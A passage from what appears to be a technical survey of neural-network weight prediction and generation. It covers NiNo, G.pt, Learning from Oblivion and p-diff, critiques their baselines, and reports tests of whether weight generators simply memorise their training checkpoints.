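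NiNo's jumps save far fewer steps than they are meant to skip. On one CIFAR-10 task, Adam needed 8,607 steps, while NiNo needed 4,323 with four jumps. On the schedule above, those jumps would be meant to skip about 18,400 steps in total, but they saved fewer than 4,300. The training objective may be one reason, because when a weight could go either up or down, the forecast with the smallest expected error is usually close to no change.

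### Meta-training and its cost

The training data came from 1,000 runs on four small tasks. For two of the tasks, Knyazev and colleagues trained convolutional networks with about 15,000 weights to classify images, with 300 runs on CIFAR-10 and 300 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For the other two, they trained small GPT-2-style Transformers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in LM1B, a collection of news text. The Transformers had 1.2 million weights in one task and 1.6 million in the other, with 200 runs each. About 1.5 million of the roughly 1.6 million saved checkpoints came from the image classifiers, whose weights were saved every four steps.

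Meta-training NiNo on this collection took less than seven hours on one GPU, but producing the collection took much longer. The 400 language runs lasted around 24,000 steps each. A slightly larger language model in the same study took 0.13 seconds per step on an Nvidia A100, and at that speed the 400 runs would need about two weeks of GPU time. NiNo saved about an hour in the largest experiment described below, so it would take a few hundred such runs to save as much time as the training data took to produce. Later users do not have to repeat this work, because the trained predictor and the checkpoints are public.

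A larger predictor or more data might help. NiNo's meta-training error was much lower on four runs than on all 1,000, which suggests it was too small to fit the whole collection. But versions of NiNo with more than three layers or a width above 128 were harder to train.

### Results on nine tasks

Knyazev and colleagues tested NiNo on new runs of the four training tasks and on five unseen tasks, which used other datasets or larger networks. For each task, they set a target accuracy or loss based on ordinary Adam or AdamW training and counted the steps needed to reach it. The table shows the average reduction in steps.

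| Method | Four training tasks | Five unseen tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 29.6% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Weight Nowcaster Network (WNN) | 27.6% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| WNN with NiNo's scaling and horizon | 42.3% | 37.7% | 39.8% |
| NiNo with the old graph | 37.1% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| NiNo | 50.6% | 47.6% | 48.9% |

NiNo lost only three points on unseen tasks, which is good evidence that it did not simply memorise its training runs. But the unseen networks were tiny, with at most 3.4 million weights.

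The original WNN did no better than a linear fit, even though it had learned from the same 1,000 runs as NiNo and a linear fit needs no training data. Knyazev and colleagues suspect that WNN had learned only a very simple rule. Layerwise scaling and the shrinking horizon together raised its saving by 13.3 points, from 26.5% to 39.8%. Adding the graph of connections between neurons contributed less, raising the saving by a further 9.1 points to 48.9%.

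The linear fit did not get the same changes. It always predicted 1,000 steps ahead, while NiNo predicted several times further early in training. An improved version of the linear fit gave more weight to recent checkpoints and saved 28.0%, but kept the fixed horizon. A linear fit whose horizon started long and then shrank might save more, or it might diverge. Testing one would have shown how much of the improved WNN's gain requires a learned predictor.

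### Against a learned optimiser

NiNo was also compared with a learned optimiser, with both trained only on the small FashionMNIST task. On new runs of that task, the learned optimiser did best of all the methods. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, it fitted the training images but did poorly on held-out ones, while NiNo did well on both.

Knyazev and colleagues suggest that NiNo transfers better than the learned optimiser because Adam still makes most of the steps and NiNo forecasts from the new network's own history. A learned optimiser makes every step itself, so errors carried over from its training task can accumulate. However, they used an existing learned optimiser trained on a single task, because retraining it on all four would have taken too much computation. The experiment therefore shows only that this optimiser transferred badly, and one trained on more tasks might do better.

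Because NiNo is used rarely, it also adds little to training time. The increase was about 0.5% for a Transformer with 7 million weights, compared with over 5% for the learned optimiser.

### Larger networks

The savings were smaller on most of the larger networks. On GPT-2-style models trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, NiNo saved around 40% of the steps at 7 million weights and 15% at 29 million. It saved about 30% on a 111-million-weight model in the style of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. That model was a harder test of transfer because NiNo's meta-training included no Llama-style models.

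The 111-million-weight model is no deeper or wider than the 29-million-weight model: both have six layers and 384 hidden units. Most of the additional weights belong to its much larger vocabulary.

At this size, each forecast took 13 seconds and used almost all the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU, even though NiNo passed messages along only 5% of the edges. The forecasts added only about 1.5% to the training time. Much larger models would need a version that splits the forecast across many GPUs.

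### Was the baseline's learning rate too low?

A poorly tuned baseline optimiser leaves more room for NiNo to save training steps. Knyazev and colleagues describe their baselines as tuned for each task, but their appendix gives the same learning rate, 2×10⁻⁴, for all the language tasks, taken from the earlier work on WNN. This rate may have been too low for such small Transformers, which often train well at higher rates.

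They did vary the learning rate on the Llama-style model. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 24 corresponds to choosing evenly among 24 tokens.

| Learning rate | AdamW, 10,000 steps | AdamW, 14,000 steps | With NiNo, 10,000 steps | With NiNo, 14,000 steps | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
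| 1×10⁻⁴ | 31.85 | 28.12 | 26.18 | 24.01 | 36% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 26.29 | 24.44 | 24.36 | 22.37 | 29% |
| 4×10⁻⁴ | 24.81 | 23.59 | 24.10 | 22.52 | 21% |
| 6×10⁻⁴ | 24.50 | 23.30 | 23.82 | 22.52 | 14% |
| 8×10⁻⁴ | 25.03 | 23.74 | 24.49 | 22.98 | 14% |

At the usual learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, AdamW took 14,000 steps to reach 24.44, and NiNo did slightly better in 10,000. But AdamW alone reached 24.50 in 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁴. Raising the learning rate saved almost as many steps as NiNo, without any meta-training.

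The fairest comparison lets each method use its best learning rate. AdamW's best result after 14,000 steps was 23.30, and NiNo's was 22.37. Interpolating between NiNo's results at 10,000 and 14,000 steps suggests that it would reach 23.30 after about 12,100 steps. That would save 14% of the steps, less than half of the saving at the usual learning rate.

A saving of 14% makes training about 1.16 times as fast. In a blog post about the method, *NiNo*, Knyazev argues that even a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 times from a learned optimiser usually does not justify the extra engineering needed for large-scale use. The argument applies equally to NiNo.

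Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the same weakness in many claims about new optimisers. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast in a widely copied recipe for a language model with 100 million weights. They conclude that many published twofold speedups simply reflect a weak baseline. NiNo's average saving of 48.9% is also a roughly twofold speedup.

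Even so, NiNo does more than imitate a higher learning rate. It still saved 14% at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁴, where faster movement alone should have made the results worse because AdamW was already past its best rate.

### Learning-rate decay and checkpoint averaging

The baselines also used a constant learning rate, whereas most practitioners lower it towards the end of a run, which lets the weights settle. Replacing the weights with forecast ones can have a similar effect. Batch noise far in the future is unpredictable, so a predictor trained to minimise error will tend to leave it out, and the predicted weights will be less noisy than those of any actual checkpoint. Some of NiNo's benefit may come from this noise reduction, especially on the image tasks, where the constant learning rates were high.

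Averaging checkpoints removes noise without any forecasting. In *Stop Wasting My Time!*, Kaddour (2022) proposed latest weight averaging (LAWA), which averages the weights saved at the end of each of the last few epochs, six by default. Training continues from the unaveraged weights. In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) adapted LAWA to language models with up to 12 billion weights by spacing the checkpoints further apart.

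Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) ran the most thorough test of LAWA in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*. They compared it with a heavily tuned relative of AdamW that already used a decaying learning rate, on seven large tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. LAWA reached the targets in 78% of the steps the baseline needed, on average. They estimate that it cuts the GPU time for the whole set of tasks by 15%.

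Ajroldi and colleagues also explain the saving. The averaged weights performed much like those of a shorter run with faster learning-rate decay, so averaging gave much of the benefit of decay earlier in training. The improvement was largest when the learning rate stayed high, and it almost disappeared by the end of a run whose rate decayed to zero. NiNo's main baselines used constant rates, so they are the kind of run that averaging should help most. But averaging did not fully replace decay, which gave better final results on nearly every task.

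GradReason shows how misleading a step count can be here. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues counted how many ordinary epochs each method needed to come within half a percentage point of the final accuracy of the standard 80-epoch recipe. The recipe itself took 66 epochs on average. Their fixed rule, which mostly averages snapshots, took 45, about a third fewer, in the 11 of 12 runs that reached that accuracy. But when they compared the rule with the shortest decayed schedule that reached the target, its advantage was too small to detect.

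Shortening a decayed learning-rate schedule often lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 in the same study, training for 60 epochs instead of 80 lowered accuracy by 0.23 points for ResNet-18 and 0.16 for MobileNetV2, though by 0.91 for ViT-Tiny. A method that saves 25% of the steps is useful only if it loses less accuracy than shortening the schedule by the same amount.

But NiNo's gains are unlikely to come from smoothing alone. In GradReason, the benefit of averaging disappeared after one ordinary epoch, but NiNo's improvement lasted. In *NiNo*'s training curves for a small language model, perplexity kept falling between jumps and stayed well below ordinary Adam's. NiNo reached a perplexity of 231 after about 3,400 steps, while Adam needed about 5,300. The jumps did move training forward, although Adam's learning rate may have been too low on this task.

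The only NiNo experiment with a decaying learning rate used a Transformer with 11 million weights, trained on small ImageNet pictures for 50 epochs. NiNo raised the final accuracy from 49.6% to 50.4%. To avoid divergence, Knyazev and colleagues had to multiply every predicted change by 0.1. The predicted changes may have been in a useful direction, but they were too large to apply in full. Knyazev and colleagues compared only the final accuracies, so the number of steps saved is unknown.

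### Lookahead and Muon

Other optimisers make periodic jumps with a simple formula. Lookahead keeps two copies of the weights, one fast and one slow. The base optimiser trains the fast copy for a number of steps, the slow copy moves part of the way towards it, and the fast copy restarts from there. If training takes a weight from 0.10 to 0.16 and the slow copy moves halfway, training resumes from 0.13. This step back from the latest weights reduces noise, but it does not predict future weights.

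Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, turned this into something much closer to extrapolation. They added momentum, a running total of past movements in which older movements count for less:

s = w − w_fast

b = μ·b_previous + s

w_new = w − η(μ·b + s)

Here w is the slow copy, w_fast is the fast copy after training, μ sets how long past movements count, and η sets the size of the jump. If the base optimiser moves a weight by the same amount d in every cycle, b settles at −d/(1 − μ) and each jump becomes η·d/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.75 and η = 0.8, the jump is 3.2d, more than three times the base optimiser's own movement. Movements in changing directions largely cancel. The jump is therefore a kind of forecast that uses two settings, μ and η, instead of a trained network.

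With those settings and a jump every 100 steps, SNOO trained a language model with 300 million weights to AdamW's final loss in 78% of the steps AdamW took. AdamW had a tuned, decaying learning rate, so this 22% reduction is stronger evidence than NiNo's 14% at a constant rate, although the tasks differ. Kallusky and colleagues estimate that in much larger runs, on up to 2,048 GPUs, AdamW would need 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to match SNOO.

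Muon instead changes every training step. Adam scales each weight's update separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a layer's whole weight matrix so that no single direction dominates. Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimisers gave a speedup of at most 1.4 over carefully tuned AdamW for models with 100 million weights, or 29% fewer steps. For models with 1.2 billion weights, the speedup was only about 1.1, or 9% fewer steps.

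They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse while the learning rate decays, so a lead for NiNo at a constant learning rate is weak evidence that it would lead at the end of a run with decay. NiNo could also be combined with Muon, since it can in principle make its jumps on top of any base optimiser. *SNOO* reports that its own jumps work with both Muon and AdamW.

### Replications and larger trials

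As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of NiNo or a trial on a language model with more than 111 million weights. Han and colleagues list it in their survey among methods that maintain or improve the stability of training, but NiNo's jumps had to be reduced tenfold to keep the ImageNet run from diverging. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues discuss NiNo without running it, as does McEntire, who points out that it accepts every forecast without first checking the loss.

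McEntire's experiments offer some evidence about larger models, but only for linear and quadratic rules. On a language model with 1.5 billion weights, during moderately calm phases of training, linear forecasts lowered the loss in 37% of attempts when they looked five steps ahead and in 6% when they looked 100 steps ahead. At 64% of checkpoints, the model was too unsettled to attempt a forecast. The linear forecasts used two checkpoints only 50 steps apart, so they were more exposed to noise than NiNo's, which use five checkpoints. The runs also covered only the first 2,000 steps of training.

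Periodic jumps without a learned predictor have worked on much larger models. *MuLoCo*, which is designed for training across many machines, combines Muon with the kind of jump used in SNOO, and it remained competitive with strong baselines at 15 billion weights.

A better test of NiNo would train the Llama-style model with and without NiNo under each of four methods: LAWA, SNOO, Muon, and AdamW with a tuned, decaying learning rate. One run takes about three and a half hours on one GPU at the measured 0.91 seconds per step, so the whole test could be done in a few GPU-days.

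## Asking a generative model for weights with a chosen loss: G.pt

With NiNo and the predictors before it, the horizon says how far ahead to look, and the predictor returns one forecast. With G.pt, the user instead chooses how good the network should be. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*, trained this generative model on saved runs. It takes a checkpoint, the checkpoint's loss and a requested loss, and it outputs new weights that should have the requested loss. Many settings of the weights can have the same loss, so G.pt learns a probability distribution over them and draws one at random:

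p( θ* | θ, ℓ*, ℓ )

Here θ is the earlier checkpoint, ℓ is its loss, ℓ* is the requested loss and θ* is the later checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint can come from any point in a run, including the random initialization.

### How G.pt learns from saved runs

To make one training example, Peebles and colleagues pick a run at random and then two of its 200 checkpoints, which can be any distance apart. The earlier one becomes θ and the later one θ*. Each run has 19,900 possible pairs, so the 10,228 MNIST runs used for meta-training provide about 200 million.

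The later checkpoint's recorded loss serves as the requested loss, so poor checkpoints are useful too. A pair that goes from a loss of 2.3 to 1.5 is a correct example of what to output when the user requests 1.5.

G.pt is a diffusion model, so meta-training adds noise to the later checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint stays clean. Each weight of the later checkpoint, after rescaling, becomes

√ᾱ · θ* + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

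where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 noise levels. For example, a weight of 0.5 with ᾱ = 0.64 and ε = −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. G.pt has to recover the 0.5 using all the noisy weights, the clean earlier checkpoint, the two losses and the noise level. Meta-training minimises the squared distance between its estimate and the true later weights. Diffusion models for images often estimate the noise instead, but Peebles and colleagues found that estimating the weights worked better.

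G.pt is a transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens, so the weights have to be split into tokens. For MNIST, each token holds up to 1,000 weights from one layer. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs, so its first matrix has 7,840 weights and needs eight tokens. The second matrix and the two sets of biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) need one token each, for a total of 11. Two checkpoints need 22 tokens, and the two losses and the noise level add three more.

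Every token has its own small layer that converts its contents into the transformer's internal format. Further layers convert the transformer's output back into weights. Because these layers fit only one arrangement of weights, G.pt, unlike NiNo, cannot process a network of a different shape.

G.pt uses a residual connection to add the earlier weights to the transformer's output, so the transformer only has to produce the change. Peebles and colleagues also set the output layers to zero before meta-training, so G.pt initially predicts no change. Together, these choices made meta-training much faster.

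G.pt has to learn permutation symmetry from examples, whereas NiNo's graph has it built in. Peebles and colleagues therefore randomly reorder the hidden neurons in each pair of checkpoints. They apply the same reordering to both checkpoints because neurons keep their positions during a training run. This can turn each pair into millions of equivalent pairs. Without this augmentation, G.pt could fit its training runs closely and still fail on new starting weights.

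### The data

Peebles and colleagues used three tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Cartpole, a simulation in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. Cartpole networks have a return, or total reward, instead of a loss.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10,728 | 56,840 | 50,026 |
| Saved checkpoints | 2.1 million | 11.3 million | 10 million |
| Weights in each network | 7,960 | 5,370 | 1,250 |
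| Weights in G.pt | 378 million | 639 million | 347 million |
| G.pt weights per network weight | 47,500 | 119,000 | 278,000 |

The dataset contains over 23 million checkpoints from more than 100,000 runs. Each combination of task, architecture and performance metric has its own G.pt model. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have two each, one for loss and one for classification error, and Cartpole has one for return. Peebles and colleagues released all five models and the 425 gigabytes of checkpoints.

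The dataset is large, but the runs for each task vary little. They all used the same architecture and optimiser settings, such as SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.1 on the image tasks, and differed mainly in their random starting weights.

### Results

A single G.pt update to random weights produced networks that SGD and Adam needed thousands of steps to match. Peebles and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimisers. Both overtook G.pt when given enough steps.

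Within the range of the training data, the networks' performance followed the requests well, though less closely on CIFAR-10. Requests for better performance than the best checkpoint in the data largely failed. When Peebles and colleagues requested a test loss of 0 on MNIST, they got an average of about 0.2. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, later found that the networks generated by the released MNIST model averaged 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the final checkpoints of the training runs.

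G.pt can also target quantities that gradient descent cannot optimise directly, such as classification error. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves all the network's answers the same, so the gradient of the error is almost always zero and gradient-based training has to use a smoother substitute. To target the error itself, G.pt only needs the recorded error of each checkpoint.

G.pt was meta-trained with losses and errors measured on the test images, so it could have learned which weights happen to suit those images. Peebles and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of similar photographs. Requesting a lower loss on the original test images also lowered the loss on CIFAR-10.1.

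G.pt's output can be fed back in as its next input, with another request for a low loss. This usually helped only a little, but it helped much more when the starting weights came from an initialisation method absent from the training data. In that case, one update gave a worse MNIST network than usual, but repeated prompting produced good ones within ten updates. This is probably because the first output already looks more like the checkpoints in the training data than the starting weights did.

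Meta-training G.pt on checkpoints from the middle of each run improved its results even when it skipped that stage in a single update. When Peebles and colleagues used only the first and last checkpoints, the test loss after one update rose from 0.2 to 0.32.

A good output could still have little to do with the run that would have followed from the same starting weights. Peebles and colleagues tested this by taking starting weights from held-out runs and checking whether each output was closer to one of that run's own 200 checkpoints than to any of the millions in the training data. On CIFAR-10 and Cartpole it always was. On MNIST it usually was, but the share fell to 15–20% for the lowest requested losses and errors, which are the ones anyone wanting a good network would request. The test is also rather lenient, because the 200 checkpoints include the starting weights, so an output that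 barely differed from them would pass. Zeng and colleagues later found that the MNIST model's outputs closely resemble particular training checkpoints.

### A predictor 47,500 times larger than the network

G.pt's size follows from its design. A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention matrices and 8d² in the two matrices after them. Twelve layers of width 1,536 therefore have

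12 × 12 × 1,536² ≈ 340 million weights,

or more than 40,000 for each of the MNIST network's 7,960. The layers that convert tokens add about 37 million. Each network weight needs 1,536 numbers to read it from the earlier checkpoint, another 1,536 to read it from the noisy one and 1,536 more to write the result. The total of 377 million agrees well with the 378 million that Peebles and colleagues report.

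Peebles and colleagues tried six sizes of G.pt, from 2 million to 858 million weights, apparently on CIFAR-10, the only task with enough runs for that experiment. Models with fewer than 60 million weights largely failed on new starting weights, and performance was still improving at the largest size. Training on more checkpoints helped up to 5 million, but doubling that to 10 million brought no significant gain.

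The same design would be impractical even for a small language model. For GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, the token layers alone would need about 570 billion weights, even if the rest of the transformer did not grow.

Generating weights also takes a lot of computation. Each generated update requires 1,000 passes through the transformer, one for each noise level. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per transformer weight and token, so with 340 million weights and 25 tokens, it takes about 17 billion operations, and the full update takes about 17 trillion. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight and example, or about 72 billion in total to train a network of 7,960 weights on 60,000 images for 25 epochs.

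By this estimate, one G.pt update on MNIST takes nearly 240 times as much arithmetic as training the network from scratch. A faster sampling method would reduce this, but even five passes would take more arithmetic than the whole training run. The gap is smaller in practice, because GPUs run a large transformer far more efficiently than a tiny classifier. It is also smaller for CIFAR-10, because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image and so takes more arithmetic to train.

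G.pt also needs many training runs for its data. The MNIST runs lasted 25 epochs each, or 268,200 epochs in total. Even if meta-training and generation took no compute, G.pt would have to replace 10,728 complete runs of the same small network to save as many epochs as its data took. For CIFAR-10, it would have to replace 56,840. By the earlier estimate, NiNo needs only a few hundred uses to make up for the training that produced its data, and it works on other networks.

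G.pt saves training steps, but it rarely produces a better network than the best checkpoint in its data. Anyone who has trained 10,728 MNIST classifiers could therefore use the best of those instead. The computation G.pt requires would be justified if one model could serve many architectures and tasks, but Peebles and colleagues trained each model on only one architecture and one task. They describe the work as a step towards learning new learning algorithms from data.

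### What sampling adds to a forecast

The main advantage of a distribution is that it can represent different outcomes separately, such as the equivalent networks A and B from the permutation symmetry example, whose average is useless.

G.pt minimises squared error, as a single-forecast predictor might, but at every noise level. When the later checkpoint is pure noise, G.pt's best estimate is the average of A and B. Sampling moves only slightly towards that estimate and leaves most of the noise in place. By chance, the partly denoised weights soon lie closer to one of the networks, say A. The best estimate then shifts towards A, and further steps move the weights in that direction until they are close to A. Different starting noise could have led to B.

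Peebles and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST. With the starting weights and requested error fixed, G.pt produced networks in separate low-error regions of weight space when given different noise. The noise affected both the order of the neurons and their small details. Changing the starting weights had a larger effect than changing the noise, so the starting weights determine much of the outcome before training begins.

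A user can also sample several networks and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Han and colleagues suggest that doing so might find a better model than any in the training collection. There is little sign that G.pt can do this, because it handles requests beyond its training data poorly.

A faithful sample reproduces the batch noise of real checkpoints, which an averaged forecast largely removes, so the average may be the better forecast when all the likely outcomes lie close together. Sampling is most useful when they fall into separate groups, as A and B do.

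### Generation from an earlier checkpoint since 2025

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built another model that, like G.pt, takes both an earlier checkpoint and a requested loss. The nearest successor is Gradient Flow Matching, by Shou and colleagues, which starts from a run's early checkpoints and moves the weights step by step in learned directions. It uses flow matching, a technique related to diffusion. It does not take a requested loss, and it always returns the same forecast for the same input. Unlike G.pt, it could forecast a network with a different number of layers from those in its training data, though only for tiny networks with the same number of weights.

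Other recent generators learn from the course of training but start from random weights. *Learning to Learn Weight Generation via Local Consistency Diffusion (2025)* trains a diffusion model on four points from each run instead of only the first and last. In *Learning an Efficient Optimizer via Hybrid-Policy Sub-Trajectory Balance*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Lo-Hp, which generates a whole path through weight space, drawing the next weights at each step from a bell curve with a learned centre and width. Meta-training rewards it for ending each stretch of the path near the matching checkpoint of a real run. It uses unlabelled examples from the new task to identify which task the weights are for.

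Guan and colleagues compared Lo-Hp with a version that aims only for the final weights. On a CIFAR-10 transfer task, Lo-Hp reached 64.3% accuracy and the other version 61.3%. This fits with G.pt's loss of quality without intermediate checkpoints. They also varied how many recorded steps each generated step covers:

| Recorded steps per generated step | Accuracy | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.97% | 6.1 ms |
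| 2 | 64.25% | 2.9 ms |
| 3 | 62.58% | 2.1 ms |

Doubling the stride halved the time and cost less than a point of accuracy, but a stride of three cost much more.

Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, also used flow matching to imitate training. They showed that if the training steps are very small and free of batch noise, the ideal direction at every point is the exact downhill gradient of the loss. A perfect generator of this kind would have to produce that gradient without access to the training data, so the necessary information must either be stored in its weights or come from a description of the task provided by the user. Storing it in the weights may help explain why G.pt needs so many of them for a single task. In some experiments, Saragih and colleagues instead gave the generator a sample of images from the dataset.

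*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights (2025)* likewise treats weight generators as learned optimisers that learn directly from saved checkpoints, and suggests public collections such as G.pt's as training data. Work on much larger networks has mostly used a different approach. For example, the generator in *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation (2026)* works from a description of the architecture, without a training run to continue. The paper reports generated image classifiers with up to 26.8 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as G.pt's MNIST network. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, describe generating complete checkpoints at the scale of the largest models as an open problem.

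### Predicting weights from more data by reversing forgetting

The predictor in *Learning from Oblivion* instead estimates the weights a network would have if it had trained on more data than actually exist. The paper calls these "knowledge-overflowed" weights.

The method first trains a network on the full dataset, then fine-tunes it on half of the data, then on half of that half, and so on. At each stage the network loses some of what it learned from the discarded examples. In reverse order, the saved weights look like those of a network trained on more and more data. If one weight is 0.13 after fine-tuning on a quarter of the data, 0.15 after half and 0.16 after the original training, the trend suggests that it would be slightly above 0.16 with a dataset twice as large as the original.

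A network with 9,425 weights makes this forecast. It treats each weight separately, much like the Weight Nowcaster Network, and uses five saved values and the differences between them. It returns a single forecast, so it is not a generative model. Feeding the forecast back in gives an estimate for four times the data, and repeating this gives one for eight times.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 92.40% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 without any weight prediction. The table gives the accuracy when CIFAR-10 training started from predicted weights instead.

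| Predictor | Twice the data | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 79.58% | 72.70% | 66.54% |
| Linear fit | 92.70% | 92.40% | 92.13% |
| Learned predictor | 93.00% | 93.27% | 93.55% |

The learned predictor's lead over the straight line grew from 0.3 points to 1.4 as the horizon lengthened. Kamarthi and Pittner had used the exponential curve successfully, but it did very badly here because this method extends the sequence backwards, the direction in which the curve diverges instead of levelling off.

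The learned predictor also helped on larger tasks. It raised the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet by 0.3 to 1.4 points on five other image datasets.

It is less clear that the predicted weights resemble those from training on a larger dataset. When the forecast started from half of CIFAR-100, the weights it predicted for twice the data led to 92.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while actual training on all of CIFAR-100 led to 92.40%. An accurate forecast should match the real result, so some of the gain may come from something else, such as the predicted weights happening to be easier to fine-tune.

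The method also saves little computing time. Training on half of CIFAR-100 took 3,800 seconds, and the forgetting stages raised this to 7,372, almost as long as the 7,600 seconds for the full dataset. The forecast took three seconds. The method is therefore most useful when no more data are available. A fairer baseline would spend the extra 3,572 seconds on further training with the same half.

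## Generating finished networks, and the test for memorisation

G.pt starts from an earlier checkpoint. Other generators don't need one. They learn from a collection of trained networks, then turn random noise into the weights of a new network. If the new network works well and differs from every network in the collection, the generator has learned something general about the weights that training produces. If the new network is a copy, the generator has only memorised the result of earlier training.

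### Neural Network Diffusion

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Diffusion*, built a generator called p-diff, where the p stands for parameter. Running a diffusion model directly on the weights took too much memory, so they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a list of weights into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into weights. They trained it to minimise the squared difference between the original and restored weights, and added noise to both the weights and the code so that the decoder would also work on codes that were not in its training data.

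A diffusion model then learns to generate new codes, and the decoder turns them into weights.

In the main experiments, p-diff generates only a tiny part of a network. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, it generates the 2,048 weights in the last two batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals passing through them. The other weights come from ordinary training. P-diff also generates complete networks, but the largest has only 81,000 weights.

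On CIFAR-100, the best of the ordinary ResNet-18 checkpoints had 77.4% accuracy and the best of 200 generated versions had 77.9%. On ImageNet the figures were 69.5% and 70.4%. But Wang and colleagues also averaged the weights of the ordinary checkpoints, which requires no generator, and got 77.7% on CIFAR-100 and 70.3% on ImageNet. The generated CIFAR-100 networks also averaged 77.7% accuracy, so the extra 0.2 points come from picking the best of 200.

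### Why the training checkpoints are near-copies

To collect examples for p-diff, Wang and colleagues trained one network until its accuracy stopped improving. They then trained only the two chosen layers for another 300 steps and saved a checkpoint after each step. One step barely changes the weights, so consecutive checkpoints are almost the same, and all 300 are identical outside the two layers. The collection therefore shows only how one solution fluctuates as the batches change.

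Zeng and colleagues later recreated this collection and measured straight-line distances in weight space. On average, a checkpoint was 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and two checkpoints picked at random were 6.9 apart. Two networks trained separately from different random starting weights were on average 46.1 apart.

To check whether p-diff was only memorising, Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between two networks by dividing the number of test images that both get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. If one network fails on images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another on 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two mistakes out of six, so their similarity is 0.33. A network's maximum similarity is its highest score against any training checkpoint, so a low value means that it behaves differently from all of them.

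The generated networks had maximum similarities of about 0.85 to 0.87 and high accuracy. Adding random noise to the ordinary checkpoints also reduced their similarity, but lowered their accuracy. Wang and colleagues concluded that p-diff produces new networks. They also found that p-diff mostly memorised when it had only ten checkpoints. When the 300 extra steps used a much lower learning rate, which made the checkpoints even more alike, p-diff did no better than added noise.

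The comparison with noise leaves out another simple explanation, that a generated network is an average of the checkpoints. If 300 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 5, each point has neighbours about 0.1 away, while the centre is 5 away from all of them. Measured by distance to the nearest point, the centre looks by far the most novel, even though it is just the average of the others. An average of checkpoints can also be more accurate than the checkpoints themselves, as with LAWA.

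### Four generators tested for copying

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation and extended the question to three other generators. Three of the four researchers had also worked on p-diff.

The other three generators were the MNIST version of G.pt, Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion. Hyper-Representations uses an autoencoder trained on small networks that classify house numbers. To generate a network, it draws a new code from the region around the codes of the best training networks and decodes it. HyperDiffusion is a diffusion model trained on networks that each store one 3D shape, here an aeroplane. Each network takes a point in space and outputs whether it lies inside the shape, so generating a new network generates a new aeroplane.

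For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training network and compared it with the usual distance from one training network to its nearest neighbour. G.pt randomly reorders neurons during training, so they checked every possible order of the ten hidden neurons before measuring the distance. The autoencoder in Hyper-Representations restores weights poorly, which lowers the classifiers' accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on average. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared its output with the restored training networks instead of the originals.

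| Generator | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

The networks differ in size, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. HyperDiffusion is the clearest case of copying. No two of its training networks were within a distance of 50 of each other, but 94.4% of its generated networks were within 10 of a training network. The generated aeroplanes also looked nearly identical to the training ones, apart from small details such as the edges of the wings.

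The evidence that G.pt memorises is weaker. The networks it generates are still 62% as far from the training networks as a newly trained network would be. Their behaviour is little evidence either way, because most accurate digit classifiers agree on most digits. Generated networks gave the same answer as their nearest training network on 98.2% of test images, while neighbouring training networks agreed on 97.9%. The gap was much larger for Hyper-Representations, where the corresponding figures were 98.5% and 75.6%.

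Zeng and colleagues then tested whether each generator gave a better combination of accuracy and novelty than adding noise to the networks it was trained on. They chose noise levels that gave the noisy copies about the same maximum similarity as the generated networks. For G.pt and Hyper-Representations, the noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the generated networks. For HyperDiffusion, they compared the shapes instead of the mistakes and found no significant difference.

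P-diff did beat noise, but two simple ways of blending its training checkpoints matched it in accuracy and similarity. One averages 16 checkpoints chosen at random. The other draws each weight separately from a bell curve with the mean and spread of that weight's training values. This second method ignores every relationship between weights, so p-diff's results are no evidence that it learned any.

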